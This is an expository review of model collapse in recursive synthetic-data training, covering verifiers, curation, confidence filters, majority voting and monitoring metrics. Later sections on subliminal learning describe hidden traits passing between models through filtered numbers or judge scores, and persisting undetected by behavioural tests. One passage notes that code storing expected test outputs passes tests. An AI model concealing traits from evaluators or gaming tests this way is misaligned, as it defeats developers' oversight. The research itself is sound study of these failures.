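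A verifier's effect on the odds of a correct answer depends only on the ratio of its two pass rates. The first verifier multiplies those odds by 4.5 each round. A verifier that passed 9% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones would do the same, although it would discard 94% of the first batch. The harmful verifier keeps more of the first batch than the helpful one (72% against 62%), so a developer can't judge a verifier by how much output it keeps.

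Selection cannot raise the probability of an answer that the model never gives. It can change the mix of questions in the next training set. If half the questions are easy (the model answers 95% correctly) and half are hard (25%), the helpful verifier passes 87% of the answers to easy questions and 38% of the answers to hard ones. Easy questions then make up 70% of the next training set. Keeping the same number of answers per question prevents this shift.

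### How accurate a verifier has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, prove a threshold for a problem with two possible labels. The inputs are real, but a model supplies the labels and gets a share $p$ of them wrong. A verifier passes correct labels with probability $\phi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$, and a new linear classifier learns from an unlimited amount of what remains. It matches the best possible classifier if

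$$p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi},$$

and gets every answer wrong if $p$ is above $p_\star$. At the threshold, the wrong labels that pass, $p\psi$, are exactly as common as the correct ones, $(1-p)\phi$. Without a verifier, $p_\star$ is 50%. The helpful verifier above raises it to 82%, and the harmful one lowers it to 40%.

The jump between perfect and useless occurs because the learner adopts the majority label, just as the most accurate image classifier always answered "nurse". In the example, a learner that reproduces the proportions of the labels would reach 87%, while one that adopts the majority label would reach 100%. The change is also less abrupt when data is limited. In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, results with a weak verifier were best at about 10,000 training examples, and more data made the model worse.

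They then trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, and it solved 20% of new cases to within 1%. New transformers trained on 10 million of its unfiltered solutions did worse than the original, but removing every solution that was off by more than 1% nearly doubled accuracy. The new model overtook the old one at a $p_\star$ of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that passes all correct solutions and a little over half of the wrong ones. The theorem puts this threshold at 0.8 for a model that is wrong 80% of the time. The gap may arise because wrong numerical answers differ from one another, so the right answer can be the most common one without being in the majority.

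A model that writes better summaries is not necessarily a better verifier. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a dataset of news articles with professionally written summaries, had it summarise all the articles, and compared ways of selecting among its summaries for training. Choosing those that shared the most words with the human summaries worked best, and training on the top eighth even beat training on the whole human dataset. But this verifier had access to every human summary, so the method still required all the human data. Selection by Llama 3, which wrote better summaries than Llama 2, was about as good as choosing at random.

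A reliable verifier can make even very poor outside data useful. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) compares this to boosting, which builds an accurate classifier from a very weak learning algorithm. Suppose a source of labels is right on only 5% of the questions that the model cannot yet answer, and a perfect verifier discards the wrong labels. If the model learns each answer that passes, the number of unsolved questions halves about every 14 rounds. With the 90/20 verifier, only a fifth of the labels that pass would be right. How useful weak data is therefore depends on the verifier, and *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists a strong, reliable quality function among the assumptions of *Escaping Collapse*.

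### A biased verifier sets the end point

Verifiers often err in a consistent direction. Yi and colleagues model this in linear regression, where the verifier has its own estimate $\theta_c$ of the true rule $\theta^*$. It passes a synthetic example if the label is close enough to what $\theta_c$ predicts. For a convenient choice of inputs, they prove that the model after $k$ rounds satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta_k-\theta_c\rVert^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta_0-\theta_c\rVert^2+\text{sampling noise},\qquad \rho<1.$$

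The noise disappears if the number of accepted examples grows without limit, and the loop then converges to the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier makes the loop converge faster, but to the same estimate.

Early results can mislead because repeated selection pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate, which may differ from the true value. Let the true value be 0, the verifier's estimate 0.3 and the first model's estimate −0.5, and suppose each round halves the distance to the verifier's estimate. The next four estimates are −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25, and later ones approach 0.3. The error drops from 0.5 to 0.1 in the first round because the true value lies between the model's estimate and the verifier's. It stays at 0.1 in the second round and then rises towards 0.3. The model still ends up more accurate than it began, but if its first estimate had been off by only 0.2, the same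 verifier would have made it worse in the long run.

Yi and colleagues tested selection by a verifier on an image generator first trained on only 500 real images of handwritten digits. In each round of retraining, a second network picked the most realistic 10% of the generated images of each digit. After 40 rounds, the generator reached an FID of 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without selection, the images degraded severely. But the selecting network had itself been trained on all 60,000 real images. Selecting networks trained on fewer real images improved the generator less, and the weakest made it worse.

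They also ran 15 rounds of news summarisation with a small language model, keeping the summaries closest to the human ones. Scores rose and then levelled off with this filter, but stayed near their starting point without it. *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* (Adapala, 2025) reports a 6.6% improvement from a similar filter over five generations of Google's Gemma 2B, measured from the score after the first round, which was lower than the score before training. With the filter, the main score was 0.1746 both before training and at the end. It ended at 0.1684 without a filter and at 0.1672 when the same number of summaries were removed at random. The filter therefore prevented a small loss, at least on the 50 test articles, but did not improve the model on this score.

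A filter can also be trained to correct the model's drift, as Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) do for simple distributions in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*. A person or a machine first labels some examples as good, and the filter learns to select data that bring the next estimate closer to the one from those examples. The loop therefore inherits any bias in the labels. Han and colleagues say that this works with a constant sample size, but their theorem also assumes that the noise shrinks to zero over successive rounds, which normally doesn't happen with a constant sample size. If the noise persists, the loop stays near its target without converging to it, as in Bertrand and colleagues' theorem for finite samples.

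### When people choose

People who use an image generator often see several versions of a picture and post the one they like best. Ferbach and colleagues analyse such choices in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They give each output a reward $r(x)$ and assume that people choose it with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. With very many versions to choose from, each round multiplies the output's probability by $e^{r(x)}$, so that

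$$p_t(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}.$$

The average reward rises to its maximum, and everything except the most popular outputs disappears. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the loop can remain stable if every round includes some real data. The amount needed depends on how strong the preference is.

For example, suppose 1% of human pictures have a certain glossy look. The model offers two pictures at a time, and people choose a glossy one over an ordinary one 75% of the time. If $g$ is the glossy share of the model's output, the chosen pictures have a glossy share of

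$$g^2 + 0.75\cdot 2g(1-g) = g\,(1.5-0.5g).$$

While $g$ is small, it grows by almost half in each round. If a fixed part of every training set consists of new human pictures, it settles at these levels:

| Human share of each training set | Glossy share in the long run |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 33% | 10% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 0% | 100% |

The change is steepest around a human share of one third, because at that share the human pictures just offset the 1.5-fold growth. With less human data, a mild preference determines most of what the model produces.

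These formulas treat all curators as having the same taste. Suppose that 60% of curators accept 90% of pictures in style A and 10% of those in style B, and the other 40% have the opposite taste. If the developer pools everything that curators accept, A passes 58% of the time and B 42%. The odds of A then grow by 38% each round until B disappears, even though 40% of curators prefer B.

A different rule for combining the same choices keeps both styles. If the first group always fills 60% of the training set and the second group 40%, the loop settles at 62.5% A. At that point, A makes up 93.75% of what the first group accepts and 15.625% of what the second accepts, and

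$$0.6\times0.9375+0.4\times0.15625=0.625.$$

But quotas don't always protect variety. If we added a style C that both groups accept 60% of the time, it would eventually replace both A and B under either rule, even though it is neither group's favourite.

### The model's own confidence as a filter

*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, NeurIPS) derives error bounds for models that filter their own output by internal confidence scores, without help from people or a better model. The paper concludes that this filtering alone can prevent collapse, even when all the training data are synthetic.

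The obvious objection is that no outside information enters such a loop. Each model depends on the human data only through the models before it, and no processing of a model's output can add information about human writing that the first model lacked. For a single update, the objection takes an exact form, which Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, use in their analysis. If a model trains on samples from its own distribution $p_\theta$, the expected gradient is

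$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Training a model on its own samples does not, on average, shift it in any particular direction, while selecting those samples by confidence shifts it only towards outputs to which it already assigns high probability.

Both claims can be true, because preventing collapse requires less than improving a model. Whether collapse is prevented depends on which model supplies the confidence scores. According to Sumit and colleagues, the method of Fu and colleagues uses the fixed base model to score several candidate answers to each prompt. That model is not retrained in the loop, so it keeps what it learned from human data. In the regression by Yi and colleagues, it would be a verifier whose estimate $\theta_c$ is the first model's estimate. Retraining would bring the estimate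 back to $\theta_c$ whenever sampling noise moved it away, so the error would stay bounded. If the latest model scores its own output, $\theta_c$ shifts with every error and cannot correct it.

Improving on the first model requires a second assumption, that it is more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the filter passes each answer with the probability the first model gave it. If the first model gets a question right 60% of the time, accuracy on that question rises to 69%, 77% and 84% over three rounds, but if it starts at 40%, accuracy falls to 31%, 23% and 16%. Repeated filtering pushes the model towards always giving the answer it initially favoured. This can raise accuracy without new information, because the model may favour the right answer but still often give another.

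A model's confidence identifies correct answers much better in some cases than in others. Feng and colleagues had the eigenvalue model produce 50 candidate solutions for each matrix. At least one candidate was correct to within 1% in 60% of cases, but the one the model rated most probable was correct in only 19%, slightly less often than if the model had produced a single solution. On the news summaries, by contrast, Llama 2 improved by training on the summaries it rated most probable. Feng and colleagues attribute this to new human-written articles, since the model could choose from eight times as many articles as it had originally trained on.

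Sumit and colleagues measured how self-training affects a model's confidence. In each of five rounds, a small Qwen3 model answered 3,000 trivia questions and trained on its own answers. Its accuracy on separate multiple-choice questions barely fell, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But on the fifth of those questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 87% to 80%. A confidence filter would keep these answers, so the filter gets less reliable as self-training continues.

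When Sumit and colleagues trained only on the more confident half of the answers in each round, the model, which started out calibrated, ended up overconfident by 4.6 percentage points. Training on a random half left it 0.3 points underconfident. The two models were almost equally accurate, and the confidence filter was run only once, so this is not evidence of collapse. They traced most of the overconfidence in their standard loop to training on each answer twice, and the rest to excluding unlikely tokens when sampling. When they trained once on each answer and sampled without excluding unlikely tokens, the randomness of the model's output stayed the same for five rounds, as expected from the zero gradient.

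### Programs and majority votes

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer by comparing it with the known solution, running code against tests, or verifying a formal proof. The check stays the same while the model changes, and it provides information that the model may lack. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that training that rewarded correct final answers raised its R1-Zero model's score from 15.6% to 71.0% on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. This was reinforcement learning, which, unlike filtering, also makes unsuccessful answers less likely, but it depends on the verifier in the same way.

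Even a program can be a biased verifier. If three tests check a function, code that only stores the three expected results passes as reliably as a correct solution, so selection cannot favour the correct solution. If code with stored results is more common in the model's output, it remains more common after selection.

Developers who lack a checker sometimes have the model answer the same question several times and treat the most common answer as correct. The next table shows what happens if each model learns from the majority of three answers by its predecessor. Every question has two possible answers. The first model is right 70% of the time on half of the questions and 40% on the other half.

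| Round | Accuracy, first half | Accuracy, second half | Overall accuracy | Chance that two answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 40% | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 78% | 35% | 57% | 60% |
| 2 | 88% | 28% | 58% | 69% |
| 3 | 96% | 20% | 58% | 80% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 10% | 55% | 90% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 3% | 51% | 97% |

Overall accuracy rises for two rounds and then falls below its starting point, because the first half stops improving while the second half is still getting worse. Agreement, the only measure the developer can observe without the right answers, increases throughout. The verifier that passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones would instead raise accuracy on both halves, to 91% and 75% in the first round.

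In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat and colleagues trained models on mathematical problems using majority votes as the reward. At first, this worked about as well as training with the true answers. With longer training, the reward favoured answers that were consistent but wrong, and accuracy collapsed. Voting can therefore be useful for a short time if the model is usually right, but one needs some questions with known answers to tell when to stop.

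### Training where the model is unsure

Confidence can also show which examples the model has not yet mastered. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose KITE, a method for models that write their own practice questions. They had found that ordinary synthetic training made Llama 3 8B better at some types of mathematical word problem it could already solve and worse at some that were difficult for it, such as algebra and scheduling.

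KITE uses the model's mistakes to estimate which skills are weak, then asks the model for new questions that need those skills. To get less predictable questions, it multiplies each token's probability by a power of its rank. With a power of 1, probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1% for "door", "letter" and "piano" would become about 53%, 44% and 2%.

The model then answers each question several times, and KITE measures how much the answers differ in meaning, giving more weight to answers to which the model assigns higher probability. KITE keeps questions in the middle of the range because a question is probably too hard if its answers differ widely, while full agreement probably means that the question is too easy or the model is confidently wrong. A weakness of the formula is that it divides the distances between each question's answers by their median, so it measures how the answers cluster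 but not how far apart they are.

Five rounds of KITE raised the average score on four reasoning benchmarks by about two percentage points for each of five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. These gains were 0.7 to 1.0 points larger than those from training on the human data alone. Self-Instruct, an older method in which the model writes questions without this guidance, produced lower scores than training on the human data alone for all five models. In a longer run with Llama 3.2 3B, scores rose for nine generations, but by less each time.

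This is good evidence that the choice of questions matters, but the training loop is not closed. Every training set includes the original human data, each new model starts from the same base model, and a stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, checks and standardises the answers. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that using gpt-5-mini makes part of the process distillation. All the synthetic methods they compared had the same help, so KITE's advantage over Self-Instruct comes from the questions, but its gain over human data may come partly from gpt-5-mini.

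A more widely reported method makes the model ignore what it already predicts confidently. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, describes a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that reportedly lets models tolerate a 2.3 times higher proportion of synthetic data. The method is truncated cross-entropy, which Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) had introduced in *ForTIFAI*, the preprint of that study. It changes the training loss for a token to which the model gives probability $p$:

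$$\text{loss}(p)=\begin{cases}-\log p & \text{if } p\le 0.9,\\ 0 & \text{if } p>0.9.\end{cases}$$

Models tend to be more confident about their own text than about other text, so this rule reduces the influence of synthetic data without anyone having to identify it.

For a Gaussian, the equivalent is to leave out the samples closest to the centre, which increases the variance of the rest. If biased sampling shrinks the variance by 10% per round, leaving out the central tenth of the samples almost exactly restores it. But if the bias is only 5%, the same rule makes the variance grow by over 5% per round, so it doubles in 13 rounds. The correction has to match the bias, and a developer may not know the size of the bias.

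The rule also has a drawback when the data are purely human. Suppose people continue a sentence one way 97% of the time and another way 3% of the time. Once the model gives the common continuation a probability above 90%, only the rare continuation still affects training, and it pushes that probability down. Below 90%, ordinary training pushes it back up. A model that fits the loss perfectly would therefore hover around 90% and produce the rare continuation about three times as often as people do.

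Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues repeatedly rewrote a set of Wikipedia passages with the latest model, added some new human text in each round, and tested how well the model remembered facts from the original passages. The score fell below 75% between the first and second rewriting with ordinary training, but only after three rewritings with the new loss. The figure of 2.3 compares these numbers of rewritings, although the preprint's summary also presents it as a proportion of synthetic data. A model that tolerated 50% synthetic data could not tolerate 2.3 times as much, which would be 115%. The preprint's conclusion instead gives the improvement as 1.7 times.

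The benchmark results are more modest. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters trained on Wikipedia text, the new loss raised the average score by 1.9 percentage points with human data alone and by 1.7 points after five rounds with synthetic data. Most of this advantage therefore does not come from resistance to collapse. On the memory test, however, the advantage grew from 0.8 to 2.2 points.

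Sumit and colleagues tried the same loss, truncated cross-entropy, in their trivia loop. Ordinary training left the model overconfident by 4.9 points, and truncated cross-entropy left it underconfident by 1.9. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 56.7% and 56.8%. This fits the method, which can slow the sharpening of a model's probabilities but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

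## Losses that average accuracy does not show

In the trivia loop, accuracy barely changed, but the model's confidence became a worse indicator of the right answer. Averages can hide larger losses than this because they weight each case by how often it occurs.

Suppose 0.1% of human documents are about beekeeping, every document has 500 tokens, and a model has a perplexity of 20. After some rounds of retraining, the model writes about beekeeping 1,000 times less often, in one document in a million. The log-probability it assigns to each human document about beekeeping falls by 6.9 nats. Perplexity, averaged over the tokens of all human documents, rises only from 20 to 20.0002. If the model then writes 10,000 documents to train its successor under the replace regime, there is a 99% chance that none is about beekeeping.

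The successor may then forget beekeeping. If its loss on every beekeeping token rises by 2 nats, its perplexity on beekeeping text grows more than sevenfold, but its overall perplexity rises only to 20.04. A benchmark of 1,000 questions would contain about one on beekeeping. Getting that question wrong lowers the score by 0.1 percentage points, well below the standard error of about 1.3 points for a model that gets 80% right.

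### More correct and less varied

*Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* measured correctness and diversity separately, using data that a program can check. In place of human data, it used 10,000 logical expressions such as "not (True and False)", all of which evaluate to True. In each of 50 generations, a new model with about 10 million parameters was trained from scratch and then generated 10,000 expressions at temperature 0.8. The paper measured diversity as the average number of edits needed to turn one expression into another, relative to their length.

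Under the replace regime, about a fifth of the first model's expressions were false, but by generation 6 every expression was true. Diversity fell steeply over the same period, and from generation 39 the model wrote only one expression. Counting distinct expressions would have revealed the loss late, because the count stayed level until about generation 10, then fell to around 400 by generation 15 and below 10 by generation 21.

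| How each training set arises | Change in diversity after 50 generations |
|---|---|
| Replace | −100% |
| Constant size, with new output replacing 10% of the data | −68% |
| Constant size, with equal parts from the original data and every earlier generation | −30% |
| Everything kept, additions 10% fresh real data | −22% |
| Everything kept, additions 25% fresh real data | −11% |

Accuracy rose because the minority of false expressions disappeared, not because the models got better at logic. When the original expressions were all false, the output became entirely false. With equal numbers of true and false expressions, one of five runs moved quickly to true ones, one moved quickly to false ones, one drifted slowly towards true ones, and two stayed balanced for the ten generations of the test. The low temperature probably explains why the minority disappeared. If true and false were a simple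 two-way choice, sampling at a temperature of 0.8 would take an 80% majority to 98.6% in five further rounds, which is close to what happened.

These are old results from a tiny model, with only one run for each row of the table. But a newer study found a similar loss in medical data, where the rare cases are often the important ones. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 synthetic data points, including clinical notes, medical images and reports on them. Without human verification, findings such as pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) vanished from the output, and the patients described were increasingly middle-aged men. The models' confidence in their diagnoses stayed high. After two generations, physicians who did not know where the documents came from judged them clinically useless.

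### Wrong answers in the right format

In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for a stage at which a model still writes well but gets facts wrong. They repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model, on 8,000 short Wikipedia passages. The previous generation of the model had written 25%, 50% or 100% of this text. After each round, the model answered 500 multiple-choice questions on five subjects, including geography and world religions.

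With 25% synthetic text, the model began to give well-formed but wrong answers only in later generations. This happened sooner with 50% and early with 100%, where the answers then became incoherent. One question was why the Spanish came to the Americas. In the 25% run, the model at first gave the right answer, expanding Spanish territory, with a probability of 99.9%. By generation 6 it gave the wrong answer, "escaping oppression at home," with a probability of 94%, which rose to 98% by generation 10.

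In the fully synthetic run, the model's perplexity on its own text stayed level between generations 5 and 10, but its perplexity on human text rose sharply. A developer who kept some human text for testing would have seen that something was wrong, though not which facts were disappearing.

Keisha and colleagues also did not include a run with only human text. Gemma 3 1B had already learned to follow instructions, and many rounds of training on encyclopaedia passages might damage that ability even if humans wrote all the passages. *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) includes this control, a model that trains on the same human data in every round.

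Question format also affected when the decline appeared. On American history, with 50% synthetic text, accuracy collapsed by about generation 6 when the prompt contained worked examples, but stayed above chance until about generation 8 when the prompt asked for a short answer.

Keisha and colleagues slowed the loss by choosing training passages that resembled the test questions on world religions. Accuracy on that subject then fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation instead of 0.84. To use this method, a developer would have to know in advance which subjects need protection.

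### Does falling entropy give early warning?

If test scores change late, a measurement inside the model might change sooner. *Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) proposes tracking the entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed set of prompts and raising an alarm when it falls below half its initial value. Entropy is high when the model spreads probability over many possible tokens and low when it concentrates it on a few.

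Zhang tested this on a small model trained on TinyStories, with a synthetic share that rose to 100% by generation 4. The alarm came before visible collapse in all five runs, typically in generation 4 rather than 6. But Zhang counts a collapse as visible only when perplexity has risen to five times its lowest value and never recovers. The results for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text show how much depends on this choice:

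| Generation | Entropy, no intervention | Perplexity, no intervention | Entropy, 10% human data | Perplexity, 10% human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

Without intervention, entropy crossed the alarm threshold of 1.74 in generation 4, three generations before perplexity reached five times its minimum. But perplexity had already more than doubled by generation 4, so a developer watching for a doubling would have noticed the problem in that same generation, and one watching for a 5% rise would have noticed it earlier.

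With 10% human data, the alarm was false. Entropy crossed the threshold in generation 2, but the model never collapsed, and by generation 10 its perplexity was slightly better than at the start.

Entropy began to fall while perplexity was still improving, so it provides some information that perplexity does not. But entropy also falls when a model learns a new kind of text well, so it would be more useful alongside separate tests on rare subjects.

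Zhang also used entropy to control the loop, reducing the synthetic share whenever entropy fell. This prevented collapse on TinyStories, with an average synthetic share of 27% and a final perplexity of 11.9. A constant share of 27% did better, at 10.9, as did a random reordering of the controller's decisions, at 11.6. The extra human data therefore seems to have prevented collapse, rather than the timing of the controller's decisions. Zhang argues that nobody would know the right constant share in advance and that the controller should do better when the quality of the data changes, but the experiments did not test such a change.

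The evidence only partly supports the claim that models become harder to repair before they visibly fail. After a short repair with 0.5% human data, perplexity was 64 for the model from generation 2, 57 for generation 4, 92 for generation 6 and 124 for generation 8. Repair became harder only at generation 6, when collapse was typically already visible. A longer repair with 10% human data brought perplexity to between 37 and 41 for all four models.

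### Variables that no later model can use

Some losses happen before the final model is trained. In genetics, for example, a researcher may have thousands of measurements per sample and keep only those most strongly related to the outcome, a step called screening. If an earlier model supplied the outcomes, screening ranks the measurements by how well they predict that model's output. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies what happens when this is repeated.

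Suppose a screener keeps exactly as many variables as are truly relevant. Its margin is the score of the weakest relevant variable minus that of the strongest irrelevant one. If sampling error changes each score by at most $\varepsilon$, the screener is certain to keep every relevant variable when the margin is above $2\varepsilon$, and certain to drop at least one when the margin is below $-2\varepsilon$.

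Retraining shrinks the margin. In Zhang and Chen's linear model, each generation fits $r$ examples with $p$ variables, where $r$ is smaller than $p$, and chooses the smallest coefficients that fit perfectly. Each generation can therefore learn only the part of the rule that its examples determine. If the variables are uncorrelated, the average coefficient is multiplied by $r/p$ each generation. With 50 examples and 100 variables, half of its original size is left after one generation and about 3% after five.

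For example, suppose the weakest relevant variable scores 0.30 and the strongest irrelevant one scores 0.10. If the first score halves each round and random errors keep the second at 0.10, the margin between them falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and then to −0.025. The irrelevant variable now ranks above the relevant one, and a larger sample of the same labels would only reproduce this error more reliably.

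Zhang and Chen tested three screening methods on a public dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene-expression variables. Over the generations, the variables selected by all three methods differed more and more from those selected with real labels. To isolate the damage from screening, the researchers then fitted a new model to the selected variables using real labels. Its error still increased, because real labels could not restore variables that screening had removed.

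By the earlier result, accumulation keeps the error bounded, but Zhang and Chen show that it protects variable selection only if the combined labels still rank the relevant variables first. Keeping a fixed share of real labels also helps, though it may not separate close scores unless the sample grows. Language models do not normally discard input variables, so the result applies most directly to statistical pipelines with many measurements and few samples.

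### Drift depends on the source text

The same training loop can damage one kind of text and leave another almost unchanged. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) compared two collections of Twitter posts, two of Reddit posts and one of Wikipedia paragraphs in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*. In each of 20 generations, they fine-tuned a base model, chosen at random from four small ones, on 4,000 texts from a growing pool. They then added 4,000 more texts to the pool, some from the model and the rest from people. They had a larger language model rate the quality of the output, and they measured its diversity by how similar the texts were in meaning.

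A general collection of tweets showed almost no loss when one sixteenth of the added text was synthetic. The loss grew as the synthetic share rose to about one half, then levelled off. One Reddit collection lost both quality and diversity, while tweets by US senators and the other Reddit collection lost little. On Wikipedia, the drop was largest at intermediate synthetic shares, perhaps because the models' own biases interacted with the human text.

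To find out which properties matter, Kovač and colleagues divided four of the collections into 800 clusters and ran the loop twice on each. Clusters with a more varied vocabulary deteriorated more, significantly so in 11 of 18 regressions. Higher-quality text deteriorated less. Text with more varied meanings also deteriorated less in several of the regressions. A varied vocabulary may be vulnerable because it contains more rare words. But the clusters differ in many ways, so these correlations don't establish causes.

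When Kovač and colleagues trained models on several sources together, the text generated for one source depended mostly on the human data from that source. A score averaged over the whole web could therefore stay level while one forum's style or subject matter disappeared. They also found that political bias could grow, shrink or reverse, depending on the leaning of the human posts.

### Several models instead of one

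Different models make different mistakes, so a group that trains on its combined output might lose less than a single model. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 copies of OPT-125M or GPT-2. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text equally among each group's models. After each round, they pooled the models' output, shuffled it and divided it again.

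A single model did best at first because it had all the human data. Its perplexity then rose quickly, and groups of four had the lowest average perplexity over ten rounds. Groups of 16 started badly but improved over time. The best group size increased with the number of rounds Hodel and West counted. With a larger version of OPT, single models deteriorated faster and groups had a greater advantage. The advantage also persisted with 10% human data in each round and at several sampling temperatures.

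Differences between the models may explain only part of the group's slower decline. Each model in a group of 16 trains on a sixteenth of the data, so in ten rounds it processes less text than the single model does in one. This gives it less opportunity to move away from the pretrained model, which would slow its decline even if all 16 models were the same. The main experiment also used beam search, which makes collapse unusually fast. Average perplexity, the measure used, can't show whether a group preserves rare subjects that a single model loses.

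### Traits that pass through numbers

A model's behaviour can also change without any visible sign in its training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the experiment works. Researchers tell a teacher model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers. A filter removes any answer that contains more than numbers, and a student model trains on the answers that remain. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

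In the original experiments, this worked only when teacher and student came from the same starting model or from models with closely matched behaviour. A short calculation shows why a shared start matters. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared parameters and $\Delta$ the small change that gives the teacher its trait. On any set of prompts, this changes the teacher's outputs by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student takes a small step of size $\eta$ to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, measured by squared error, its parameters change by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. Then

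$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's parameter change, $\Delta$, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher acquired its trait through a gradient step on text about owls, imitating the teacher's numbers cannot, to a first approximation, make the student worse at predicting that text. The argument fails if the student starts from a different model, because $\Delta$ would then refer to another network's parameters. Even with a shared starting model, the argument doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire a noticeable preference.

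Later experiments show that the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A setting called rank determines the addition's size. Before training, a Qwen2.5 model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when training could change all the weights. It also largely disappeared, falling from 50% to 13%, when the researchers removed the standard system prompt used during training.

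Nief and colleagues may go too far in concluding that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports one in Llama 3 models, produced by training only the table that turns tokens into vectors or by adding extra tokens to the system prompt. A shared starting model may not be strictly necessary either. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites another group's finding that ordinary language, unlike numbers, can carry a trait between different architectures.

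A trait can even pass to a model that never sees the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model with a hidden preference scored the student's own answers. The preference reached the student in 17 of 48 experiments, six of which used only numbers. In any loop that uses a model as its verifier, the scores can therefore influence more than the quality they are supposed to measure.

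A student model may pick up the subject of its teacher's trait more than the teacher's opinion of that subject. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that students' internal representations of unrelated images shifted towards the subject whether the trait was loving it, hating it or merely thinking about it.

### From one step to ten generations

A single transfer between models shows that removing all mention of a trait from synthetic data may not remove the trait. Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait would grow, fade or persist over later generations, using a preference for owls. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model until it mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. Each later generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on the numbers from its predecessor.

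In three such chains, the share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% to 56% in the first generation and to 21% by the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. If every generation had kept only 56% of the previous one's share, about 0.3% would have been left after ten. Later generations lost much less on average, so the first loss is a poor predictor of later ones. Ten generations were too few to tell whether the trait would disappear or settle at a low level.

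These chains were also more favourable to transfer than a typical chain. Eight teachers all mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, depending on the teacher. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because those chains' teachers had high pass rates.

Without the standard system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls altogether. But their internal activations differed from the original model's in the same direction as the teachers' did. Adding a tenth-generation model's difference to the original model's activations made the original model mention owls in 19% of its answers, even without the system prompt. A behavioural test under the wrong conditions could therefore miss a trait that the model still has.

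*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) studied traits that were visible in the training text, including flattery, superstition and contempt for people. When each generation started from the original model and learned from its predecessor's text, the traits mostly stayed the same or faded. A trait clearly increased in only 12 of 270 runs with generated documents. In similar experiments with chat answers, increases often came with incoherent output, such as answers made up almost entirely of emojis, and usually disappeared when the researchers repeated the run with different random seeds.

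The result changed when Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. They always marked the latest model's answer as preferred to the original model's and continued training the same weights. Every round then pushed the model in the same direction, and traits grew reliably under many settings. The answers mostly remained coherent, although their sentences became shorter. Restarting from the original model in each round stopped traits from growing in all but one setting, which combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset. In that setting, the trait stopped growing after the second round.

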